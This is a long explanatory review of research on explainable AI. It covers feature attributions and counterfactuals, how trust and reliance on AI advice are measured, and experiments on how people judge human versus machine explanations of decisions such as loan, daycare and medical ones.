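# Why people distrust explanations of AI decisions, and what this means for human oversight

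## What counts as an explanation, and how distrust of it is measured

Banks, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis or a school place. An AI explanation is any account shown to a person of why such a system gave a particular output, and the research field that produces these accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI. Some of the demand for explanations comes from law. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives citizens a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Much of the rest comes from an expectation that people will trust a system once they have heard its reasons. Experiments on that expectation have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers have tested different kinds of explanation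 on people in different positions and measured different reactions.

### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses anyone below 60. An applicant with a modest income and £9,000 of debt scores 50. The bank could explain the refusal in at least four ways.

A feature attribution scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. For this (invented) applicant it might look as follows.

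| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the score of an applicant who is average in every respect | 65 |
| Income | −7 |
| Existing debt | −13 |
| One late payment | −3 |
| Years in current job | +8 |
| This applicant's score | 50 |

In the most common family of explanation methods, a baseline and the scores of the features must add up to the model's output. *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines this as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where f(x) is the output, φ₀ is the baseline and φ₁ to φ_M are the scores of the M features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods belonged to this family. They also proposed SHAP, which computes the scores using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

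The rule matters when features interact. For example, this applicant's income alone, with everything else average, might lower the score by 4 points and the debt alone by 10, but the two together by 20, because the model penalises debt more heavily at low incomes. Counting income first attributes 4 points to income and the remaining 16 to debt. Counting debt first attributes 10 to each. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives the 7 points for income and 13 for debt in the table. The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem behind SHAP leaves open how to define the model's output when some features count as absent, and that this choice has consequences. If the bank used a typical successful applicant with a score of 74 as its baseline, the feature scores for the same refusal would have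 to sum to −24 instead of −15.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. If the applicant had owed £5,000 instead of £9,000, with everything else the same, the score would have passed 60 and the bank would have made the loan. The applicant could not have worked this out from the attribution, because with income still low, reducing the debt to the average would add 16 points, not 13. In *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, Langenbucher suggests that counterfactuals might suit credit scoring in particular, along the lines of a 2025 decision by the Court of Justice of the European Union.

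The bank could also point to similar past cases, such as five borrowers with comparable incomes and debts, three of whom failed to repay. The applicant would then have to infer which similarity affected the decision.

The last kind is a written rationale, an explanation in ordinary sentences, now usually written by a language model. It might read, "Your existing debt is high for your income, and you made one payment late. Your steady job counted in your favour, but not by enough." This is the easiest of the four to read, but nothing in the format ensures its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what actually produced the output. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding paragraphs from a language model to explanation graphics raised people's own ratings of how well they understood the system and how much they trusted it. The rise in perceived understanding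 helped account for the rise in trust. A sense of understanding can be wrong, as in the illusion of explanatory depth, where people believe they understand how something works until someone asks them to explain it.

### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Much of this work rests on an assumption that Kästner, Langer and colleagues, in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (2021), named the explainability-trust hypothesis. It holds that "explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder", where a stakeholder is anyone who uses the system or is affected by its results. They collected more than a dozen statements of the hypothesis from the technical literature. Some were unqualified ("explainability will also enhance trust"), while others referred only to appropriate trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found the same assumption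 in those papers, supported by unclear evidence or none.

Some evidence supports the hypothesis. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found large differences in average trust in a loan-approval experiment: 2.98 on a five-point scale among people who saw no explanation, 3.51 with a basic explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one. But the AI systems varied in quality, and while experts' trust tracked that quality, novices responded most to whether there was an explanation. Novices' higher ratings may therefore be weak evidence that the explanation helped them judge the system.

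Kästner and colleagues list three ways an explanation can fail to raise trust. The person may already trust the system completely. The person may not understand the explanation, or may be unable to use it to assess the system. Or the explanation may reveal a fault in the system. This last possibility is the basis of a rival view that a good explanation should sometimes produce distrust.

The best-known demonstration comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, an early and popular explanation method. They deliberately built a bad image classifier, training it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call an animal a wolf whenever the background was snowy. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, and asked whether they trusted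 it to work in the real world. Ten students did. After seeing explanations that highlighted the parts of each image behind the prediction, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample was small, every participant had taken a graduate course in machine learning, and no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations in between. Still, the fall in trust was clearly the right response, even though it would count as a failure under the plain version of the hypothesis.

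One way to settle what should count as success is to separate trust from trustworthiness. For Kästner and colleagues, trust is an attitude that a person holds, while a system is trustworthy for that person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing so. Either can exist without the other, as when a judge trusts a racist risk-assessment tool or an elderly driver distrusts a navigation system that works very well. Explanations contribute to trustworthiness by supplying the justification, whether or not they change anyone's attitude. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, similarly defend the phrase "explainability fosters trust". They draw on an account of trust as "anti-monitoring", roughly a readiness to rely on something without watching over it, and connect explanations with the question of when less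 monitoring is justified. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) grants that people trust what they understand, but argues that they may also need trust because explanation is difficult.

On any of these accounts, we can judge whether a drop in trust after an explanation is good or bad only if we know how much the system deserved trust in the first place. Many questionnaires treat distrust as the low end of a single trust scale. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, draw on psychological research to argue that trust and distrust are separate dimensions. In their account, low trust is an absence of confidence, whereas high distrust is active vigilance, and a person can have high trust and high distrust at once, using a system readily while watching for its mistakes. They acknowledge that empirical work on this distinction is limited.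 If the distinction holds, a loan officer who has become more watchful and one who has merely lost interest could get the same score on a single scale.

### Attitudes, actions and the person reacting

Trust is what people report, usually by rating their agreement with a series of statements. One widely used questionnaire, Trust in Automation, is scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on each item, with five items reversed so that a higher total always means more trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of explanations for an optimisation system, the average total rose from 56.4 to 59.9 when people saw explanations in the form of rules. The rise was statistically significant but modest compared with the variation between individuals (the standard deviation was 8.0 at the start).

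Reliance is what people do with the advice, and it is only loosely related to the trust they report. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire scores and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the differences in behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people may follow a system they do not much trust because doing so saves time or reduces their workload. An explanation can also change reliance without changing reported trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that, with a classifier of middling accuracy, people who saw a faithful explanation reported no more trust than people who saw none, but showed the highest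 rate of trust when it was measured by how they changed their own answers after seeing the prediction.

Reactions to an explanation also depend on the person's role. The reviewer sees the AI output and can accept or overrule it, while the affected person is the subject of the decision, such as a loan applicant. A loan officer who reads that debt lowered the applicant's score by 13 points wants to know whether the score is right. The applicant may want to know whether it is fair, whether anything can be done about it, and whose interests it serves. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a health insurer that uses a system to predict illness and raises premiums accordingly. Even if independent agencies have certified that the system meets every technical requirement, the customer has grounds for distrust because the insurer profits from overestimating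 the risk. A more accurate explanation of the score would not remove that conflict of interest.

The difference also affects how researchers measure distrust. They can compare a reviewer's decision with the AI's advice, but an applicant usually has no such decision to make, so studies of affected people depend on ratings of trust and fairness. Experiments on reviewers often don't test people who do the job in question. Of the 22 studies of reliance covered in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 recruited novices, mostly through crowd-work platforms.

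### Measuring reliance

When the answer is a number, researchers commonly use the weight of advice. The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone prices a used bicycle at 160, the AI advises 130, and the person settles on 145. The weight is (145 − 160) / (130 − 160) = −15 / −30 = 0.5, so the person moved halfway to the advice. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it fully, and a negative value means they moved away from it. The fraction is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and unstable when the two are close. For example, with the same advice of 130, a first estimate of 132 and a final one of 125 give a weight of 3.5. Researchers therefore cap the values, usually at 1, although Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and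 colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, allowed values up to 5 to capture people who became more confident than the advice.

The weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was good. Moving from 160 to 145 was an improvement if the bicycle was worth 130 and a mistake if it was worth 165. For decisions with a right and a wrong answer, a table of outcomes also records whether the advice was correct. For example, a reviewer might be able to accept or reject the AI's answer in each of 100 cases, 80 of which the AI gets right.

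| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 60 | 10 |
| Reviewer rejects | 20 | 10 |

Under-reliance is rejecting the system when it is right, which this reviewer did in 20 of 80 cases (25%). Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, which the reviewer did in 10 of 20 cases (50%). Calibrated reliance would bring both rates to zero. If there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one gives the right one, the reviewer makes 70 correct decisions, compared with 80 for the AI alone. A reviewer who accepted everything would also get 80 right, but with an over-reliance rate of 100%. Accuracy can therefore rise just because people accept more of the advice, so a rise is weak evidence that they have become better at judging it.

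An experiment on used-car prices shows the same thing with real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 gave them advice, which was right in 75% of cases. Half of the participants also saw written explanations of the advice.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
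|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 30.1% | 25.4% |
| Over-reliance | 60.0% | 62.3% |

Under-reliance fell by a statistically significant amount, while over-reliance rose slightly but not significantly. Participants who saw explanations made about three percentage points more correct decisions because they agreed more often with a system that was mostly correct. They were not detectably better at spotting its errors.

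In that experiment, people saw the advice before giving any answer, so the figures for following it include people who would have reached the same answer unaided. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed avoid this by asking for a first decision, showing the advice and then allowing a change. This allows two further measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. An explanation can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to correct advice more often with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones, but they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice less often than with no explanation.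 The estimates were imprecise, with the loss in self-reliance lying anywhere between 1.0% and 24.6%.

Percentages with the same name are not always comparable across studies. In the formulas that Raees and Papangelis list, over-reliance is a share of the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, whereas in the tables above it is a share of the cases in which the AI was wrong.

### Reactions to advice and reactions to explanations

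Research on advice from machines is older than research on their explanations. One of its best-known findings is algorithm aversion, a preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the term to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey and treat the aversion as a form of under-reliance. Other studies have found the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's.

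Whether people prefer advice from a human or an AI seems to depend on the task. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave more than 1,100 crowd workers identical advice, labelled as human for some and as AI for others. People acted more often on the AI-labelled advice when dating paintings, recognising cities from photographs or guessing incomes from census data, and more often on the human-labelled advice when detecting sarcasm. This matched their beliefs about who does better, since 80% thought people are better than AI at detecting sarcasm and about two thirds thought AI is better at dating paintings. Among those who changed their answers, the label made little difference to how much they changed them.

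Nobody in that experiment saw a reason for the advice, so its results only measure reactions to the source of the advice. A loan officer may discount a recommendation to refuse a loan because it comes from a machine, before reading the explanation. The officer may also agree with the refusal but think the stated reason is a bad one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats agreement with an adviser's decision and agreement with its reasoning as separate, and cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion makes people scrutinize its reasoning less.

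To isolate how people react to an explanation, researchers need four groups, which receive the same advice from a human or an AI, with or without the same explanation. Suppose that the average weight of advice is 0.4 without the explanation and 0.5 with it for the AI, and 0.5 and 0.7 for the human. The explanation then adds 0.1 for the AI and 0.2 for the human. Researchers who compared only the two groups given an explanation would find a gap of 0.2 and might attribute all of it to distrust of AI explanations, although half of that gap exists without any explanation.

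## The same explanation from a human and from a machine

Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *What to expect from opening up ‘black boxes’?*, came close to this four-group design. They asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine having a holiday request refused by either a human or an automated scheduling system. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one that appealed to equality (roughly, the same treatment for everyone) or to equity (treatment in proportion to each person's contribution).

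The researchers measured informational justice, the sense of having received an adequate and honest account of a decision. Leaving out the explanation lowered this sense when a human made the decision but not when a machine did. People may expect a manager to justify a refusal, and resent it when no reason comes, but not expect a justification from scheduling software. Greater opacity probably doesn't explain the difference, since people generally feel that they understand human decisions better than automated ones.

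Participants also rated the human higher on interpersonal justice, the sense of being treated with respect, and thought a human gave them more chance to make their case, but they thought the machine was more consistent. In a second part of the experiment, they played the decider and could hand the decision to an automated system. Those who handed over an unpleasant decision often placed the responsibility elsewhere, and they responded differently when an employee asked for the reason.

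The six groups had only about 35 people each, which is a small sample for comparing an explanation's effect between groups. Finding no effect from the machine's explanations is therefore weak evidence that machine explanations never help.

### Refusal letters with five kinds of reason

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found nearly the opposite in a much larger experiment. The researchers recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each participant read about three people waiting for a decision from a public body: an Afghan refugee who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother looking for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's degree in psychology. All three received a refusal. Half of the participants saw letters signed by an official called Meyer, and half saw unsigned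 letters with a notice that no human had taken part in the decision.

The letters also gave different kinds of reasons, and each participant saw only one kind. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was and how appropriately the applicant was treated. The table shows the average of the two ratings across all three decisions, with the daycare letter as an example of the wording. In the paper's appendix, the ratings for automated decisions appear to be swapped between the last two kinds of letter. The table switches them back, since only that order matches the gaps in the main text.

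| Reason given | Daycare example | Human | Automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refusal only | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Empty | Allocation follows "the applicable regulations" | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| General rule | Allocation depends on the capacity of the chosen centres | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Rule and counterfactual | The rule, plus: you could have had an offer if you had considered centres further away | 3.98 | 3.76 | 0.21 |
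| Rule and cause | The rule, plus: the centres you named have no free place | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

Giving a reason raised the machine's rating more than the human's. Compared with no reason, the letter that named the cause raised the machine's rating by about 1.2 points and the human's by about 0.8. The remaining gap between the two was statistically significant for the counterfactual letters and just short of significance for the causal ones.

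Henning and Langenbach call the last two kinds of letter individualised. These letters applied the rule to the facts of the case, but they were no warmer in tone than the others and did not address the applicant's feelings. The refugee's general-rule letter said that family reunification covers only spouses and minor children. The individualised versions added either that he had no such relative in Hamburg or that he could have moved there if his wife or child had lived there instead of his sister. The graduate learned that she had 8 of the 10 credit points she needed in physiological and biological psychology.

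People seem to credit an official with having looked at the case even when the letter doesn't show it. In the university scenario, participants thought a human's empty reference to the regulations was about as fair as a human's individualised reasons, but they rated the machine's individualised letters clearly above its empty ones. For the refugee, a human's general rule did about as well as a human's statement of the cause, while the machine's general rule did worse. Readers may assume that Meyer opened the file, but believe that an automated system took the file into account only if the letter contains something from it. The experiment didn't test this directly. The individualised letters were also longer and more informative, so some of their effect may come from the amount of information.

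The gap closed more fully for some decisions than for others. With individualised reasons, it was 0.06 to 0.08 points for the university place and 0.18 to 0.22 for the refugee's move, and none of these differences was statistically significant. For daycare it was still 0.26 to 0.36, compared with 0.51 to 0.81 with the other letters. With slightly more than 400 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 0.2, so the evidence that the gap closed is stronger for the university place than for the refugee's move.

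The study's design limits what a public authority could expect from copying these letters. The decisions followed clear rules, so a single fact settled each of them, and Henning and Langenbach leave open what would happen with decisions that need discretion. They also deliberately gave the same reasons in the human and automated letters, although a complex model may have no simple cause to report. The automated letters stated that no human was involved, while the human letters carried only a signature, so some of the gap may be a reaction to that statement.

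The conflict with Schlicker and colleagues arises partly because the researchers measured different things. Someone can feel poorly informed by a machine, expect nothing better, and still think the decision unfair. Where the results do conflict, the German experiment deserves more weight because its groups were about twelve times as large. It also suggests that a machine's explanation may help little if it only invokes a principle, but a lot if it mentions the applicant's own circumstances.

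### A penalty for AI or a bonus for humans

When people rate the same explanation lower if it is labeled as a machine's than if it is labeled as a human's, they may be marking down the machine or marking up the human. To tell these apart, researchers need a group that sees no label.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, included such a group. They showed 32 short comments on news stories to 505 people in the United States. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. In one, for example, the writer argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Participants either read one of four labels describing the source or were told nothing about it. People using AI assistance had in fact written all the comments. Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5, and at the end rated their trust in the commenter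 on the same scale.

| Label | Logic of sound comments | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Trust was much higher with the human label than with no label, and no lower with the AI label. At face value, this means people favoured humans but did not penalise AI.

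The unlabelled comments may not be a neutral baseline. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rank the sources by preference, 461 of the 505 put "no source disclosure" last, and many described undisclosed sources as suspicious. If the missing label also made people suspicious during the task, it would have lowered the baseline and could have hidden a penalty for AI. But the ranking question came after the task and drew attention to the missing disclosure, whereas the unlabelled group had simply read comments. General suspicion should also have lowered the ratings of sound comments, and those hardly differed between groups. A bonus for humans is therefore the more likely explanation, but some penalty for AI remains possible because people may have distrusted the unlabelled comments.

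The human label affected how people judged the fallacious comments, raising their ratings by almost a full point. People who saw the AI label noticed the flaws about as well as people who saw no label. Participants in the two groups whose labels credited mainly a human also finished faster, in 25 minutes instead of 28, and were just as confident in their judgments. They may have read less carefully because they trusted the source. Participants rated their trust last, so those ratings may also partly reflect how many fallacies they had noticed by then. Since half the comments were fallacious, the lower trust in the AI commenter was more justified than the higher trust in the human one.

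The effect of the mixed labels depended on whether the human or the AI was named first. "Human with AI assistance" produced most of the bonus, and participants tended to imagine a person's ideas polished by software. "AI with human assistance" produced no detectable bonus. Participants imagined a machine's ideas checked by a person, which is closer to what happens when a human reviewer approves automated decisions.

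Research on advertising also suggests that people rate work more highly when they know a human was involved. In an experiment described by MIT Sloan, people preferred AI-generated marketing and campaign copy when they did not know the source. Learning that a human had been involved raised their opinion of the human work, while learning that an AI had produced the copy did not change their opinion of it. The researchers called this "human favoritism". *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, by Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, compared human labels with AI labels on rephrased text, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell human from AI text in a blind test but favoured text with the human label by more than 30%. This comparison shows that the label matters, but not whether raters were marking up text labelled as human or marking down text labelled as AI.

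Although news comments and advertisements don't explain decisions, they are relevant because a reviewer who reads a written rationale also has to judge whether its reasoning is sound. If the human bonus carries over, the reviewer will accept a bad reason more readily from a colleague than from a machine.

### Separating the label from the content

In all these experiments the content stayed the same while the label changed. In practice, humans and machines also write different things, and readers may react to those differences. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied the source and the label separately. They took 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by an early-2024 version of GPT-4, and gave them correct or incorrect labels. Participants rated on five-point scales how satisfied they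 would be with the advice and how much empathy it showed.

In the first experiment, with 641 people, the AI's advice scored higher under every label.

| Actual author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| AI | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Even AI advice with an AI label (3.91) scored higher than human advice with a human label (3.64). The differences between labels did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. However, nearly a third of the original participants could not recall the label they had seen. The researchers excluded them, but the rest may not have paid much attention to the label either.

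Festor and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 500 people, showing the label on every page next to an icon of a person or a robot. The AI's advice again scored higher for quality, at 4.05 against 3.46 for the human advice. This time the label mattered too. Advice labelled human scored 3.91 and advice labelled AI scored 3.60, so the label had about half as much effect as the content. People also rated AI-labelled advice lower on emotional empathy, meaning that its author seemed less likely to have felt something similar. The label had no significant effect on whether the author seemed to recognise the friend's feelings or care about them.

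The paper's conclusion that there was little bias against AI fits the first experiment better than the second, in which a clearly visible label lowered the rating of advice that people otherwise preferred. The researchers had also chosen the advice that sounded most human, and GPT-4 had written its texts under instructions to seem human, so more obviously artificial text might provoke a stronger reaction.

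The unlabelled advice complicates the idea of a human bonus. Its ratings were close to those of advice labelled human, and advice labelled AI was rated lowest, which reverses the pattern for news comments. These differences were small and not significant, but the reversal has a plausible explanation. Readers of an unlabelled text guess who wrote it, and a label can change their minds only if it contradicts that guess. An experiment may therefore show a penalty for the AI label when readers assume that a person wrote the unlabelled text, perhaps because it sounds human, and a bonus for the human label when they suspect a machine.

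*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) instead kept the label fixed and varied whether a human or a machine made the explanation. Its 136 participants checked answers to questions about short passages and believed that everything they saw came from an AI. In the main comparison, the explanation was a saliency map, a form of feature attribution that highlights the words most relevant to an answer. Some participants saw highlights that other people had made to explain their own answers. Others saw highlights computed from a language model using either integrated gradients or a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which both trace the model's output back to the words of its input.

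Participants found the human highlights more helpful than either kind of machine highlight. They rated them 1.2 points higher than the integrated gradients highlights on a five-point scale, a gap several times the effect of a label in the relationship-advice experiments. Since everyone believed the highlights came from an AI, the gap cannot be a reaction to the source. The ratings matched how the highlights looked, since the human and machine versions overlapped by only about a fifth and the machine's were more scattered.

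The experiment doesn't show that people explain better than machines. Highlighting only the AI's answer in the passage was about as helpful as the human highlights. The human highlights also didn't make people trust the AI more or judge its answers more accurately, although with about 15 people per group the experiment could have detected only large differences. Pafla and colleagues suspect that participants approved of highlights on the words they would have picked themselves. If so, their ratings measured plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is, whether or not it is faithful. There was no reason to expect the human highlights to be faithful, because the people who made them were explaining their own answers, not how a model worked.

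The human advantage disappeared for written explanations. Participants rated human and ChatGPT explanations similarly for quality and helpfulness. They trusted ChatGPT's explanations less than sentences copied or closely paraphrased from the passage, perhaps because ChatGPT's were wordier. The groups were again small, but the result fits the relationship-advice experiments. When a language model gives reasons in ordinary sentences, readers have little cause to prefer a human's version for its content alone. A preference for a human's written explanation is therefore more likely to come from the label, while a preference for a human's highlighted words may come from the explanation itself.

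### When the gap appears

Whether people trust humans and AI differently overall can depend on the task. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes an experiment in which 291 people saw social media posts that either an AI or human fact-checkers had marked as false. Some posts came with contradicting evidence, some with a note about suspicious wording, and some with no explanation. Participants preferred an explanation to none, and overall they trusted the AI and human fact-checkers equally.

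There were two opposing beliefs behind that equality. Participants thought machines were objective and accurate, which raised their trust, but lacked human judgment, which lowered it. They considered AI better at spotting telltale features of the language and humans better at comparing evidence from several sources. Liao, the lead researcher, thinks such offsetting beliefs may explain why earlier comparisons of human and AI fact-checkers gave inconsistent results. Beliefs could also offset each other when people judge explanations of decisions. People may expect a machine to cite patterns in the data, but find a reason that weighs conflicting evidence more credible from a person. An average over both kinds of reason would show little difference between human and machine.

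People found health advice modestly more credible from a human than from an AI. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg in which 1,502 American adults read identical advice from a human nurse, a specialised AI nurse or ChatGPT. On a five-point credibility scale, the human nurse scored 3.53, the AI nurse 3.13 and ChatGPT 3.21. The two AI sources did not differ significantly, so calling the AI a nurse did not make it more credible.

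The researchers also varied whether the advice matched what most people would expect. All of it was medically accurate, but intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12. This gap is about as large as the one between the human and AI sources. It was wider for advice about whether to seek emergency care for chest discomfort than for advice about whether to eat eggs on a cholesterol-lowering diet. Landrum suggests that an AI system giving surprising advice when the stakes are high should explain why the advice makes sense. The experiment did not test whether such an explanation would help, and Landrum wonders whether people would respond to its content or merely to its presence. The German letters give some support to both possibilities, since even the empty reason raised fairness ratings and the individualised reasons raised them further.

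Participants who were sceptical of conventional medicine considered the AI nurse and the human nurse equally competent, while less sceptical participants considered the AI nurse much less competent. This finding was exploratory, and the researchers are running another study to check whether it holds. If it does, the gap depends partly on how much people trust the human alternative, and it could be small among applicants who already distrust a bank's staff or a public office.

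Finally, most of these experiments asked people to judge something that did not affect them. The German participants read letters to other people, and the participants in the nurse experiment read other people's conversations. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes research that treats this bystander's perspective as a possible reason for conflicting findings on human and AI advice. Schlicker and colleagues asked participants to imagine that the refusal was their own, and theirs was the experiment in which a missing explanation counted against only the human. That may be a coincidence, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Researchers could test whether the perspective matters by sending the same letters to people who are waiting for a decision of their own.

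## Why people think they understand human decisions better

Readers of the German refusal letters seemed to assume an official had looked at the file, even when nothing in the letter showed it. They may have felt they already knew how officials decide. Psychologists have found that people often feel they understand how a decision is made better than they can explain it, and that this gap is larger when a human decides than when a machine does.

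People generally overestimate how well they understand how things work, an effect that Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002 as the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts their test. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (capital cities), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta).

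One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. People make the same mistake about decisions. Most people know that a parole judge considers a prisoner's record, but few could say how much weight the judge gives it compared with a steady job.

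### Judges, recruiters and radiologists

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) applied the test to human and algorithmic decision-makers in three experiments with about 400 online workers each. Participants read about a judge estimating a prisoner's risk of reoffending, a recruiter evaluating video interviews, or a radiologist diagnosing a disease from MRI scans, or about an algorithm doing the same task.

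Half of the participants rated their understanding of the process straight away, from 1 (do not understand at all) to 7 (completely understand). The other half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know something, and then gave a rating. Nobody rated twice, so the lower ratings in the second group can't come from people lowering an earlier rating to match what the researchers seemed to expect.

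| Decider | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm (reoffending) | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm (interviews) | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm (scans) | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People also overestimated their understanding of algorithms, but by about half as much or less. After trying to explain the process, they felt they understood the judge barely better than the algorithm.

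The recruiter still led by 0.80 points, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Some of that lead may reflect real understanding, since many people have sat through job interviews and some have conducted them. The experiments can't show whether it does, because they measured how confident people felt, not whether their explanations were correct. Participants also had no information about how the decider worked. Bonezzi and colleagues acknowledge that an actual explanation might narrow or widen the gap, depending on how complex the algorithm is.

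### Projection

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to projection, which means using one's own mind to guess what goes on in someone else's. People who wonder how a judge assesses a prisoner may imagine doing it themselves and assume the judge thinks the same way. Earlier research had found that people project more onto those who seem similar to them. An algorithm seems less similar to them than a judge does, so people should project less onto it.

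If that is right, people who become less sure how they would make a decision should also feel less sure that they understand the judge, but no less sure that they understand the algorithm. To test this, the researchers told some of their 400 participants that the risk of reoffending is easy to assess and that ordinary people are good at it. They told the rest that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. The first group rated their understanding of how they would assess the risk themselves at 4.53, and the second group at 3.98. Participants then rated their understanding of how a judge or an algorithm does it, explained the process, and rated their understanding again.

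In another experiment, with 400 people, the researchers changed how similar the decider seemed to participants. Half of the participants first wrote about fundamental ways they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm. A separate check found that this exercise made the radiologist seem less similar to them, but did not change the perceived similarity of the algorithm, which was already low.

| Preparation | Human, before explaining | Human, after | Algorithm, before | Algorithm, after |
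|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending: told it is easy | 4.64 | 3.26 | 3.96 | 3.23 |
| Reoffending: told it is difficult | 3.76 | 3.29 | 3.99 | 3.08 |
| Scans: no preparation | 4.17 | 3.11 | 3.23 | 2.72 |
| Scans: listed differences | 3.25 | 2.89 | 3.51 | 2.86 |

Hearing that the task was difficult stopped participants from feeling they understood the judge better than the algorithm, and listing differences did the same for the radiologist. Neither method significantly changed how well they felt they understood the algorithm. In the first of these experiments, participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated more closely with their ratings of the judge (0.76) than with those of the algorithm (0.48).

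These results have other possible explanations. Participants who learned that people find the task easy could have concluded that a judge, being a person, must use a simple method, without considering their own method. Listing differences from a radiologist may have reminded participants of the radiologist's years of medical training, and so of how much they did not know. But each of these alternatives explains only one experiment, while projection predicts both results, so it is the simpler explanation. Projection is probably not the only cause, since some of the illusion remained after the researchers disrupted it.

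Projection won't always lead people to favour humans. Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that someone who prefers candidates of their own gender may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so trust an algorithm more.

### Demands for transparency and trust in the decision

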